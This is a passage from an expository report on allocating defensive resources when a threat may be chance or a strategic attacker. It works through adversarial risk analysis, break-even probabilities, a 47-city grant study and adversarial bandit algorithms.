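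Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, object that an attacker who maximises expected value would choose the best option every time, not 47% of the time. Paté-Cornell and Guikema had said that the spread of probabilities across attacks partly reflects the defender's uncertainty about what the attackers value, but their rule gives the same spread however much the defender knows. The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Adding 10 to the value of every outcome leaves the attackers' preferences unchanged, yet raises the probability of the least attractive attack from 1% to 15%.

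Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks introduced in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), derives the spread from the defender's uncertainty instead. The defender describes what the attacker might value and believe, with a probability for each possibility. A computer draws one set of values and beliefs at random, works out that attacker's best attack against a given defence, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which attack k is best becomes p(k | d), the probability of attack k if the planner chooses defence d. The planner then picks the defence with the lowest expected cost,

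Σ p(k | d) × C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the average cost of defence d under attack k.

If the attacker cannot see the defence, the probability of an attack depends on what he guesses about d, not on d itself. Rios and Rios Insua give an example in which the US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights. The government believes it faces one class of terrorist with 80% probability and another with 20%. In the simulation, the first class attempts a hijacking 84% of the time and the second 39%, which gives 75% overall. On a scale from 0 to 100, using marshals scores 74.0 for the government and not using them scores 45.9.

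The scores are only as reliable as the invented inputs, but the decision is less sensitive to them. Having marshals scores 72 if there is an attempt and 80 if there isn't, while having none scores 28 and 100. Marshals are better whenever the probability of an attempt is above 31%, and both classes of terrorist are more likely than that to make one. If the terrorists could see the marshals and always gave up when they were present but attacked when they weren't, the scores would be 80 with marshals and 28 without. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) has a case like this, in which attacking an undefended system is worth 60 to the attacker and his best option against a defended one is to stay away.

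Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, complain that game theory leads to "pessimistic and expensive solutions" because it assumes that opponents will do as much damage as possible. Rios and Rios Insua quantify this in another example, where a defender has split resources equally between two sites and a site's chance of surviving an attack equals its share of the resources. If the attacker knows the split, the defender should keep it equal, and the attacked site has a 50% chance of surviving.

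But this defender believes the attacker overestimates the resources at site 1. In the simulation, the defender does best by openly moving 15% of total resources to site 2. The attacker still thinks site 2 is weaker and attacks it 94% of the time, so the attacked site survives about 63% of the time. If the attacker has learned the true split, he attacks site 1, which now survives only 35% of the time. The move is worthwhile unless the chance that the attacker knows the split is above about 47%.

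Banks and colleagues use "concept uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about how an opponent decides, as distinct from uncertainty about what the opponent values and from chance in the outcome. A planner might assign a one-third chance to each of three possibilities: the opponent plays the game-theoretic equilibrium, he ignores the defender's reasoning, or he assumes the defender ignores his reasoning and plans accordingly. The planner could also assign some probability to there being no opponent, and so treat whether the threat responds to the defence as a matter of probability.

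The method is only useful if the planner can supply these beliefs. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) notes that very little information is available about how adversaries score outcomes. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting to argue that expert probabilities for such events are slightly less useful than random guesses. Their argument is a strong reason to distrust a figure like 75%, but a weaker reason to doubt that a probability is above 31%.

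Modelling the attacker's view of the defender's view of the attacker could lead to an endless series of further levels. Rios and Rios Insua stop at the level where the defender has no more information, assign an uninformative distribution there, and check whether the recommendation depends on it. They concede that the calculations would become intractable for real problems with hundreds of possible decisions.

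There is little evidence that the method works. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) reports that the method helped a traveller in a designed experiment on a model of convoy routing, but this doesn't show how well planners can interpret the behaviour of real insurgents. Most models of attackers are also simpler than the threat they describe. According to *Cognitive Warfare, Hybrid Pressure, and Sovereign Resilience* (2026), Hunt and Zhuang reviewed 127 attacker-defender models in 2024 and found that the overwhelming majority either cover a single round or assume the threat stays the same.

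### What the record of incidents can show

A planner who has seen no attacks for years may still face an attacker who is waiting for a better chance. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success that day is above some threshold. Suppose the chance varies at random from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An attacker with a 99% threshold will strike within a year about 97% of the time, so a quiet year is good evidence that no such attacker exists. An attacker with a 99.9% threshold will let a year pass without striking 69% of the time. If the planner thought there was a 10% chance that this second kind of attacker existed, a quiet year should lower that estimate only to about 7%.

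Effective deterrence also produces a record with no attacks. In the example where the attacker stays away from a defended system, the defender would see the same record if the attacker didn't exist. Removing the defence would show whether the attacker exists, but it would risk the attack the defence was meant to prevent.

Clusters mislead in the other direction. Suppose a company runs 20 cold stores, and each has three outages a year on average, purely by chance. A particular store has only a 3.4% chance of seven or more outages in a year, but there is about a 49% chance that at least one of the 20 will have that many. Head office should therefore expect a store manager to suspect sabotage about every other year. If one storm can cut power to several stores, clusters will be even more common.

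A random pattern doesn't rule out an opponent either. In *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, the actuary R. D. Clarke (1946) divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted the German flying bombs that had landed in each, 537 in total. If the bombs had fallen at random, about 227 squares would have had none, and 229 did. The attack on London was deliberate, but the bombs were too inaccurate to target particular neighbourhoods, so the threat was close to benign for a planner choosing where to put shelters within that area.

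Success rates can also be misleading because attackers choose which attacks to make. In an invented record from Brown and Cox, attacks of type A succeed 46% of the time and attacks of type B 11%, so the defender would naturally strengthen defences against A. But elite attackers made most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers most of the B attacks. Elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% and 10%. If the new defences push both groups towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double. The elite figure for B rests on only 11 attacks, so a real analyst should be cautious about it, but an analyst with only the pooled record would have no sign that both groups do better with B.

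The most useful evidence is how incidents change when protection changes. Because planners tend to protect places that have just had a bad year, incidents often fall afterwards even if the protection does nothing. The store with seven outages should expect about three the next year. Choosing at random which sites to protect first avoids this, but the planner must also count incidents at the unprotected sites.

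Suppose 100 similar houses have 20 burglaries a year, and 50 of them, chosen at random, get alarms. If the alarmed houses then have four burglaries and the others 16, the total is still 20, so the burglars probably moved to the houses without alarms. Comparing the two groups without checking the total would suggest that the alarms prevented 12 burglaries. With figures this small, the planner would need several years of records to be confident that the burglars had moved. Automatic tests for an opponent, covered in a later section, rely on the same idea.

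### How misclassification shows up

If a planner treats a responsive threat as chance, losses tend to shift to whatever the plan leaves out. The top-ranked attack never comes, and the planner may take this as proof that the defence prevented it, while losses rise at places or times ranked lower. If a threat responds without intent, the signs usually appear more slowly, as when a drug works well at first and then fails in more patients each year.

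Moving the protection has no effect on where or when chance incidents occur. A planner who treats chance as an opponent may spend money on secrecy and unpredictable schedules, which are useless against a hazard that cannot observe anything. Secrecy can also do harm. If a city hides its list of buildings likely to collapse in an earthquake, in case an attacker uses it, tenants cannot use the list to find out whether their own building is at risk.

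A planner who mistakes drift for a response may think each improvement to the defence provokes something worse, and so stop improving it or start looking for a culprit. The planner can check this against places that made no improvements. If losses there rose just as fast, the defence did not cause the rise.

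## Comparing the cost of the two mistakes

A planner usually has to commit money before finding out whether a threat responds to the defence, so either guess may turn out wrong, and the two mistakes rarely cost the same. The premium is the extra loss from preparing for an opponent who isn't there, and the exposure is the extra loss from preparing for chance when there is an opponent. A planner who can estimate both only needs to know whether the probability of an opponent is above or below a threshold, which can be far from 50%.

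### Concentrating the money or spreading it

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, study how to divide a limited budget among several sites, assuming that damage at each site falls linearly as spending there rises. They find that the planner should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect when the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is a strategic attacker.

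Suppose a strike would do 100, 80 and 60 units of damage at sites 1, 2 and 3, each unit of money spent at a site removes one unit of damage there, and the budget is 60. A random strike would hit the sites with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Each unit spent at site 1 then saves 0.5 on average, more than at either other site, however much the planner has already spent there, so all 60 units go to site 1. An opponent would then strike site 2 for 80. The best plan against an opponent spends 20 to lower the damage at site 1 to 80, then 40 to lower the damage at sites 1 and 2 to 60 each.

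| Plan | Spending at sites 1, 2 and 3 | Average loss to chance | Loss to an opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best against chance | 60, 0, 0 | 56 | 80 |
| Best against an opponent | 40, 20, 0 | 60 | 60 |
| In proportion to possible damage | 25, 20, 15 | 64.5 | 75 |

The premium is 4 and the exposure is 20. Golany and colleagues point out that neither solution divides money proportionally, which is the common practice. In this example, the proportional plan does worse than the plan for an opponent, whether the damage comes from chance or from an opponent.

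### Two sites with diminishing returns

Protection usually has diminishing returns, so even a planner who expects strikes to fall at random will rarely spend the whole budget on one site. In the next example, site 1 is worth 100, site 2 is worth 40, and the budget is 2. A strike on a site where the planner has spent c succeeds with probability e^(−c), so one unit of spending cuts the chance of success to 37% and two units cut it to 14%. The single strike, if random, falls on site 1 with probability 0.1 and on site 2 with probability 0.9.

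Let x be the spending at site 1 and y the spending at site 2, with x + y = 2. The average loss to chance is

0.1 × 100e^(−x) + 0.9 × 40e^(−y) = 10e^(−x) + 36e^(−y)

This is smallest when a little extra money saves the same amount at either site, which happens when 10e^(−x) = 36e^(−y). Taking logarithms gives y − x = ln 3.6 = 1.28, so the plan for chance spends 0.36 at site 1 and 1.64 at site 2.

An opponent who sees the planner's spending will strike the site where the expected damage is greater. The planner therefore does best by making the expected damage equal at both sites, so 100e^(−x) = 40e^(−y). Then x − y = ln 2.5 = 0.92, and the planner spends 1.46 at site 1 and 0.54 at site 2.

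| Plan | Spending at sites 1 and 2 | Loss if site 1 is struck | Loss if site 2 is struck | Average loss to chance | Loss to an opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best against chance | 0.36, 1.64 | 69.8 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 69.8 |
| Best against an opponent | 1.46, 0.54 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

The plan for an opponent loses 23.3 whoever strikes, because it leaves both sites equally exposed. The premium is 23.3 − 14.0 = 9.3, and the exposure is 69.8 − 23.3 = 46.5.

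### The break-even probability

Let q be the probability that there is an opponent. Choosing the plan for an opponent wastes the premium with probability 1 − q, and choosing the plan for chance loses the exposure with probability q. The two plans do equally well when (1 − q) × premium = q × exposure, which gives

break-even q = premium / (premium + exposure)

In the two-site example, the break-even probability is 9.3/55.8, or one in six. A planner who thinks an opponent is more likely than that should choose the plan for an opponent, even if chance is much more likely than an opponent. For the cold store, where the choice was between a generator and no backup, the premium was 9 and the exposure 8, so the break-even probability is 53%.

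The formula compares losses in a single strike, so the planner also has to consider how often each kind of strike would occur. In the two-site example, if chance strikes occur every year but any opponent would strike only one year in ten, the yearly exposure is 4.7 instead of 46.5, and the break-even probability rises to two in three.

The premium and the exposure both rise and then fall as the budget grows. With a budget of 0.5, the premium is 10.2 and the exposure is 39.3. With a budget of 1, they rise to 15.1 and 61.6 because more money can go to the wrong site. They fall to 9.3 and 46.5 at a budget of 2, and to 3.4 and 17.1 at a budget of 4, when even the neglected site gets reasonable protection. The break-even probability stays between 17% and 21% at all four budgets.

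### A plan between the two

The planner doesn't have to choose one of these two plans. The best plan for a given q minimises q times the loss to an opponent plus 1 − q times the average loss to chance. As long as site 1 is the opponent's preferred target, that total is

(10 + 90q)e^(−x) + 36(1 − q)e^(−y)

At the break-even probability of one in six, the two coefficients are 25 and 30, so y − x = ln 1.2 = 0.18, and the planner spends 0.91 at site 1 and 1.09 at site 2. This mixed plan loses an average of 16.1 when chance decides and 40.3 against an opponent. Its overall average loss is 20.1, compared with 23.3 for either original plan.

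| Probability of an opponent | Average loss, plan for chance | Average loss, plan for an opponent | Average loss, best mixed plan | Mixed plan's spending at site 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 14.0 | 23.3 | 14.0 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 19.5 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 0.73 |
| 17% | 23.3 | 23.3 | 20.1 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 30.7 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 1.19 |
| 44% or more | 38.8 or more | 23.3 | 23.3 | 1.46 |

Mixing helps most near the break-even probability, where the planner is least able to choose between the two plans. When the probability of an opponent is above 44%, mixing doesn't help, and the best plan is the one for an opponent, even though chance may still be the more likely threat. Below 44%, even a small probability of an opponent shifts a good deal of money. At 10%, the planner already spends twice as much at site 1 as someone who rules an opponent out.

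The cold store's battery works like a mixed plan. It costs less than the generator if outages come by chance, and less than no backup if there is a saboteur. It is the best choice whenever the probability of a saboteur is between 25% and 78%, so an owner who is unsure can buy it without first finding out whether there is one.

Mixing plans does not always help. *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information*, by Nikoofal and Gümüs, models an attacker who is either strategic, and responds to the defences, or attacks a favourite target regardless of them. After allowing for how hard the attacker will try, expected damage falls linearly as spending rises. With two sites and a limited budget, the government should concentrate on the favourite target if a strategic attacker is improbable, and spread its money once the probability passes a threshold. The threshold is at most λ/(1 + λ), where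 λ, between 0 and 1, measures how effective the attacker's effort is against each dollar of defence. The threshold is therefore never above one half, and is at most 20% if λ is 0.25.

Nikoofal and Gümüs also conclude that finding out whether the attacker is strategic is worth more to the government than finding out which target he prefers, and that the value of finding out whether he is strategic first rises and then falls as the budget grows. The two-site example behaves in the same way. At a probability of one in six, knowing whether there is an opponent would save 4.6 on average. Knowing which site chance would strike, but not whether there is an opponent, would save 2.7.

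### Shan and Zhuang's 47 cities

*Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) is the best-known attempt to estimate the cost of both mistakes with real data. It divides $675 million, which the US government gave cities under its Urban Areas Security Initiative in 2004, among 47 urban areas. It values each city at an earlier estimate of its expected property losses from terrorism, which ranges from $413 million for New York to $0.2 million for Fresno. An attack succeeds with probability e^(−kc), where c is the spending on the city in millions of dollars and k measures how effective the spending is.

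A strategic attacker sees the spending and strikes where the expected damage is greatest. A non-strategic attacker strikes with fixed probabilities that the government knows, so this report counts him as a benign threat. In the main tests he is equally likely to strike any of the N most valuable cities and never strikes the others. Shan and Zhuang then consider a government that plans for a strategic attacker when he is non-strategic, and one that plans for a non-strategic attacker when he is strategic. For each pair of N and k, they find a threshold T. Planning for a strategic attacker gives the lower expected loss as long as the probability that the attacker is non-strategic is no higher than T. This threshold equals one minus the break-even probability of an opponent.

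When N is 2, the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago. If it takes $100 million to cut an attack's chance of success to 37% (k = 0.01), the plans are as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | New York | Chicago | San Francisco | Washington | Los Angeles | Philadelphia | Loss to non-strategic attacker | Loss to strategic attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
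| For a non-strategic attacker | 400 | 273 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 57.0 |
| Best if both types are equally likely | 323 | 195 | 84 | 38 | 33 | 0 | 16.4 | 24.5 |
| For a strategic attacker | 298 | 171 | 100 | 54 | 49 | 0.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

The premium is 13.4 and the exposure is 36.1, so the break-even probability of a strategic attacker is 27% and T is 73%. If the types are equally likely, the best plan is the mixed one, which loses 20.5 on average. The plan for a strategic attacker loses only about 0.4 more.

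When N is 1, a government that expects a random attack puts all its money into New York. It loses almost nothing if it is right, but a strategic attacker strikes undefended Chicago and causes $115 million in losses. The plan for a strategic attacker loses about $21 million whether the attack is random or strategic, and T is 82%. Across the 12 combinations they tried, T was as follows:

| Spending that cuts an attack's chance of success to 37% | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 47 |
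| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 82% | 73% | 81% | 100% |
| $20 million | 99% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| $1 million | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Shan and Zhuang conclude that a government with no information about which type it faces should use the game-theoretic plan. They also varied the budget from zero to $2 billion, and T stayed above 58% for every combination of N and k. T tended to be highest when spending was effective, when N was large, or when the budget was very small or very large.

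Some of the high T values in the table are less informative than others. When N is 47, the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike any city, so the two plans are identical and a T of 100% is of no use to the government. When N is 5 and spending is least effective, the two plans differ by less than $1 million. The premium is about $0.04 million and the exposure about $0.18 million, based on the study's rounded city values. T depends only on the ratio of these two amounts, so it can be high even when the choice hardly matters. The strongest evidence comes from the cases where N is 1 or 2, because a wrong choice there costs millions.

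The game-theoretic plan does well in those cases partly because the non-strategic attacker strikes only the most valuable cities, which are also the ones that plan protects most. The plan for a non-strategic attacker leaves every other city undefended. When $20 million is enough to cut an attack's chance of success to 37%, the game-theoretic plan covers 25 cities and limits the loss to about $2 million, so the premium almost disappears while the exposure stays large.

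The 2004 grants resembled neither plan. New York had 52% of the expected losses and received $47 million, or 7% of the money. In the model where spending is least effective, an attack on New York with that much protection would cost $258 million on average. Shan and Zhuang say their results lend some support to critics who thought the grants neglected the most valuable targets.

### Testing the assumptions

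Shan and Zhuang assume that the attacker and the government value the targets identically. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) notes that security games often assume each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs. In the two-site example, the plan for an opponent loses 23.3 wherever he strikes, so his values do not affect that loss. But the plan for chance loses 46.5 because he prefers to strike site 1 when it is poorly defended. An opponent who cares more than nine times as much about each unit of damage at site 2 as at site 1 would strike site 2 instead. The plan for chance would then lose only 7.8, making it the better plan against both chance and the opponent.

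Nikoofal and Zhuang (2012), in *Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information*, stress that the result of a defensive allocation depends critically on how accurately the government estimates the attacker's attributes. They give each attribute a range instead of a single value and use a budget of uncertainty to limit how cautious the plan becomes. This protects a government against errors about what a strategic attacker wants, but not if it is wrong about whether the attacker is strategic.

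Real attackers may also choose less precisely than the standard model assumes. According to *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022), the attacker in that model always makes the best choice, even when the next best is almost as good, so a tiny change in his values can redirect the attack. If the attacker in the two-site example instead picks each site with a probability proportional to the expected damage there, he strikes site 1 nine times in ten under the plan for chance, and the break-even probability rises only from 17% to 19%.

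The next assumption, that the government knows the odds of a chance attack, favours the plan for chance over the game-theoretic plan. In the two-site example, the plan for chance relies on site 1 having only a 10% probability of a chance strike. If the true probability is above 25%, this plan loses more than the game-theoretic plan even when no opponent exists. A planner who distrusts the estimated odds therefore has a second reason to equalise the sites.

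Shan and Zhuang's strategic attacker also sees exactly how the government has spent its money. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, warn that models in which one side moves first rest on strong assumptions like this one, and that their results can fail under noisy observation or partial commitment. Suppose the opponent at the two sites can't see the spending and tosses a coin. The plan for chance then loses 38.8 on average instead of 69.8, the exposure falls to 15.5, and the break-even probability rises from 17% to 38%.

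Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, simulated 20 military assets at five bases and varied how often an enemy observes the defence. In one test, the planner's forecast gave a 95% chance of no threat and a 5% chance of a severe attack on the most valuable base. A plan that took the forecast at face value put every asset at that base. Its score, which combines readiness, coverage and cost, fell from 0.0623 when the enemy never saw the assets to 0.0224 when the enemy always saw them. A plan that allowed for the enemy's response scored between about 0.057 and 0.062 regardless of how often the enemy saw the assets.

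With two other forecasts and full observation, the robust plan scored less than half as much as the ordinary one. Norris and colleagues attribute this to their algorithm, which moved assets back and forth instead of settling, so the result reflects a poor way of computing a robust plan more than a flaw in robustness itself. The simulation also gives the robust planner the correct probability that the enemy is watching, so it doesn't test the mistake of preparing for an observer who isn't there. In a separate test that comes closer to measuring what is given up for protection, the most cautious plan had 18.3% better readiness in the worst case but lost 10.7% of the strategic value of the locations.

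It is hard to tell from past attacks whether attackers take defences into account. Nikoofal and Gümüs suggest that the hijackers of September 2001 may have ignored defences, because New York and Boston were among the cities that received the most homeland security grants between 2000 and 2008. But most of those years came after the attacks, so the grants may well have been a response to them.

Finally, Shan and Zhuang give both types of attacker the same total probability of attacking. With this assumption, the best division of a fixed budget doesn't depend on how likely an attack is, but the assumption also rules out deterrence. According to *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, more defence can lead an attacker to put in less effort or to try harder to compensate. If the opponent in the two-site example gives up whenever he expects to do less than 30 in damage, the plan designed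 for an opponent loses nothing to him and the break-even probability falls to 12%. If he responds to that plan by striking twice, the break-even probability rises to 29%.

The assumption of equal attack rates matters even more. In Shan and Zhuang's case with New York and Chicago, suppose non-strategic attacks are as frequent as before but a strategic attacker, if there is one, strikes a tenth as often. The exposure falls from 36.1 to 3.6, and the break-even probability of a strategic attacker rises from 27% to 79%. So the conclusion that the game-theoretic plan is the safer bet can reverse, even on their own data. A planner can avoid the problem by letting q stand for the share of attacks that are strategic, but that share differs from the probability that a strategic attacker exists.

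The number of targets in one attack can also matter. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* reports that a defender who assumes the attacker will strike only one target suffers higher expected losses. In the two-site example, the best plan against the opponent would stay the same if he struck both sites, because the plan that equalises the two losses also minimises their sum. But he would do more damage under either plan, and the break-even probability would rise to 23%.

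### A case where planning for chance is better

Shan and Zhuang acknowledge that T can fall below 50% in extreme cases. The example below has several targets of equal value, a small budget, and a chance threat that the planner can locate precisely.

A company has ten depots, each worth 100, and a protection budget of 2. One depot will be struck, by either a flood or a saboteur. Only one depot stands on a flood plain, so a flood would hit that one. Assume that protection works as before and that the same spending protects equally well against floods and sabotage. The plan for chance spends the whole budget on the flood-plain depot. It loses 13.5 to a flood, but a saboteur would strike one of the other nine and cause a loss of 100. The plan for an opponent spends 0.2 on each depot and loses 81.9 in either case.

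The premium is therefore 68.3 and the exposure only 18.1. The break-even probability of a saboteur is 79%, so a planner who thinks a saboteur is as likely as a flood should still protect against the flood. Spreading the money protects each depot so little that it hardly hinders a saboteur, while concentrating it prevents almost all the flood damage.

With n equally valuable sites and a budget B, the break-even probability in cases like this is

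(e^(−B/n) − e^(−B)) / (1 − e^(−B))

With a budget of 2, it is 27% for two sites, 54% for four and 79% for ten. In Shan and Zhuang's data, by contrast, New York is worth more than all the other cities together, so planning for a strategic attacker doesn't require spreading the money so thinly.

A mixed plan also helps here. At the break-even probability, the company does best by spending about 0.99 on the flood-plain depot and 0.11 on each of the others, which lowers the average loss from 81.9 to 78.4. Spending equally on all ten depots is best only if the probability of a saboteur is at least 90%. In the two-site example, the corresponding threshold for the plan that assumes an opponent is 44%.

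The result does not require certainty about where the flood will strike. If the flood-plain depot has a 50% probability of being hit, and the other nine share the rest equally, the plan for chance still puts all the money there. Its average loss to chance is 56.8, the premium falls to 25.1, and the break-even probability is 58%. If the flood-plain depot's probability is 30%, the company would put some money into every depot, and the break-even probability would be 43%.

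This conclusion depends on the budget being small. With a budget of 20 instead of 2, equal spending gives each depot 2 units and limits any loss to 13.5. The break-even probability of a saboteur then falls to 14%, and above that a planner should spread the money equally.

The assumption that money works equally well against both threats also favors the mixed plans. A flood wall, for example, does little to stop a saboteur. When the two kinds of protection don't overlap, each unit spent on one is lost to the other, and the planner has to estimate the effect of each kind of spending separately before using the break-even formula.

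## Revising the plan as evidence arrives

The break-even probability applies to a planner who must commit once. A planner who makes the same choice many times can start without deciding whether there is an opponent and let the results guide later choices. Computer scientists call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. In each round, a learner picks one of several options and sees only its result. Here, regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss from using the best single option in every round.

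Suppose a shop sends each parcel with one of two couriers. Courier A is late 30% of the time and courier B 50%, but the shop doesn't know this. Its regret is the number of extra late parcels it has compared with always using the better courier. If the delays are random, the shop can soon stop trying B, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of parcels. If a rival is bribing the couriers, the shop has to keep trying both, and even under the best rules its regret can grow with the square root of the number of parcels. Between 10,000 and a million parcels, the logarithm grows by half and the square root grows tenfold. A shop that guards against a rival who doesn't exist therefore has more late parcels than it needs to, and the excess keeps growing as it sends more.

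### Testing for chance and switching

*The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) gave the first rule that does well in both benign and adversarial environments. The version for two options has three phases.

1. Exploration. The shop picks a courier at random for each parcel, with equal odds, until one looks clearly better. After t parcels, the gap between the estimated on-time rates must exceed 24C/√t, where C is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of parcels.
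2. Exploitation. The shop mostly uses the better courier but sometimes retests the other. If exploration took 1,000 parcels, the chance of a retest is 25% at parcel 2,000 and 0.5% at parcel 100,000, which adds up to about 2,300 retests. After every parcel, the shop checks whether the results still fit the assumption of chance.
3. Defence. If a check fails, the shop switches for good to Exp3.P, a rule designed for opponents.

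One check is that the gap between the couriers stays between a third and five-thirds of the value that ended exploration. Another compares two estimates of each courier's on-time rate. The plain average counts every parcel the courier carried equally, so for a rarely used courier it mostly reflects the early days. The weighted average divides each result by the probability of choosing that courier, so that all periods count about equally. The two estimates should roughly agree if results vary only by chance, but they diverge if a courier's performance changes.

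Up to logarithmic factors, the rule's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds when an opponent chooses the outcomes, but only logarithmically when the outcomes are random.

Bubeck and Slivkins describe the rule as a theoretical proof of concept, and its constants are too large to be practical here. With 10,000 parcels and C equal to the natural logarithm of 10,000, the threshold for ending exploration is still 2.2 after the last parcel. Two on-time rates can't differ by more than 1, so the shop would never stop choosing at random. The checks also detect any departure from fixed odds, whatever the cause. Roadworks that slow one courier for a year could trigger the switch, and the shop would then guard against a rival permanently, even though it has none.

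### One rule for both worlds

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, do without the test. Their rule keeps an estimated total loss L for each option, starting at zero, and repeats the same steps in every round t:

1. Give each option the probability t/(L − x)², where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Draw an option at random with these probabilities and observe its loss.
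3. Divide the loss by the probability of the option drawn, and add the result to that option's total.

The division in the last step makes up for the rounds in which the learner didn't try the option. If the shop uses courier B for one parcel in 440, a late delivery adds 440 to B's total.

If courier A averages 0.2 fewer late parcels per delivery than courier B, their totals of late parcels differ by about 20 after 100 parcels, and the shop still uses B about 11% of the time. After 10,000 parcels, the totals differ by 2,000 and the shop uses B 0.23% of the time. If B improves or A gets worse, the gap narrows and the shop uses B more often again, without having to decide whether there is an opponent.

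Zimmert and Seldin prove that the rule's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds against any opponent, and no faster than the logarithm of that number when outcomes are random and one option is best. For two couriers and a million parcels, their formulas limit the regret to about 5,660 late parcels against an opponent. If lateness is random and the couriers' late rates differ by 0.2, the limit is about 406.

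The rule's extra regret is modest when losses are random. With many rounds and nearly equal options, a refined version has at most about twice the minimum regret possible for any learner. In simulations, it did slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a popular rule for random losses, when losses averaged close to 0.5. When the gap between the options stayed fixed but the overall level of losses changed over time, Thompson sampling's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

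A rule can have low regret and still lose a lot, because regret compares it with a single option used throughout. Suppose the couriers swap late rates after 10,000 parcels. The rule takes about 10,000 more parcels to give both couriers equal weight, and in that time it has nearly 2,000 more late parcels than a shop that switched at once. But by then the two couriers have equal totals of late parcels, so the rule's regret is about zero or even negative.

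Researchers are extending such rules to harder problems. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) gives guarantees in both benign and adversarial environments for several learners who share information, and *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) does the same for a learner who picks a combination of options in each round.

### The limits of having both guarantees

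Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, proved that no learner can have the best possible guarantee against both random rewards and an adaptive opponent. If a learner's regret on random rewards grows more slowly than the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, some adaptive opponent can make its expected regret grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

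To have low regret when payoffs are random, the learner must try the worse option very rarely, and the opponent exploits this. In the proof, option 1 always pays 1/2 and option 2 pays 3/8 on average. The proof divides time into phases, each three times as long as the last. In at least one phase the learner barely tries option 2, and the opponent raises that option's average to 5/8 from then on. If the learner then tries option 2 only five times, there is about a 28% chance that it pays off at most twice, which would look much like the old average. If the learner tries it more often than expected, the opponent lowers the average back to 3/8, so the learner gains almost nothing from noticing the change.

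Tsallis-INF doesn't contradict this result, because Zimmert and Seldin's guarantee is for pseudo-regret, a weaker measure. Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the option that is best on average over many imagined runs, so runs in which the learner beats every single option can offset runs with large losses. A planner who gets only one run has reason to prefer Bubeck and Slivkins's guarantee, which also holds with high probability in a single run, though it comes with somewhat higher regret when outcomes are random.

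### An opponent who can corrupt only some rounds

In many threats, chance produces most results and an opponent interferes with a few. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of a bot that repeatedly searches for a term to bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it, which makes the advertisement seem unpopular. They let the opponent change results by a total of at most C over all rounds. When results lie between 0 and 1, an opponent with C = 100 can completely reverse 100 of them.

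Learning rules designed for random outcomes are easy to fool because they settle most questions early. A learner that permanently drops an option once it looks worse may do so after a number of trials proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds. An opponent who corrupts only those trials can make the learner drop the best option.

Lykouris and colleagues run several learners at once. The fast ones reach a conclusion early but are easily misled by corrupted results, while the slow ones take part in only a small share of rounds. If a slow learner handles one round in 1,000 and the opponent corrupts 1,000 rounds, the slow learner gets about one corrupted result. When a slow learner rules out an option, the faster ones drop it too. The regret from corruption grows in proportion to C, the amount of corruption, which the planner doesn't need to know in advance. Lykouris and colleagues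 also prove that any rule with logarithmic regret when outcomes are random can suffer regret proportional to the corruption.

In their bound, the regret from corruption is larger when the options are closer together. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) removes that dependence. Zimmert and Seldin show that Tsallis-INF also copes with limited corruption, again in terms of pseudo-regret. For a million parcels and a gap of 0.2, their formulas give these upper limits:

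| Total corruption | Limit on the shop's regret |
| --- | --- |
| None | 406 |
| 100 parcels | 606 |
| 1,000 parcels | 1,717 |
| 10,000 parcels | 5,290 |
| No limit | 5,658 |

Once a rival can interfere with about 1% of the parcels, the limit is almost as high as if he controlled them all.

The opponent is more dangerous if he can see the learner's choice before he changes the result. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) points out that he can then save his budget for rounds when the learner tries a rare option. For the shop that uses courier B for one parcel in 440, one false report of a late delivery by B counts as 440 reports. The paper gives a rule whose extra regret is still proportional to C, but the planner has to know C.

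### Using a forecast without relying on it

A planner may also have a forecast of unknown quality. The standard example is ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 100, and the skier doesn't know how long the season will last. In hindsight, the best plan costs either 1 for each day of the season or 100, whichever is less.

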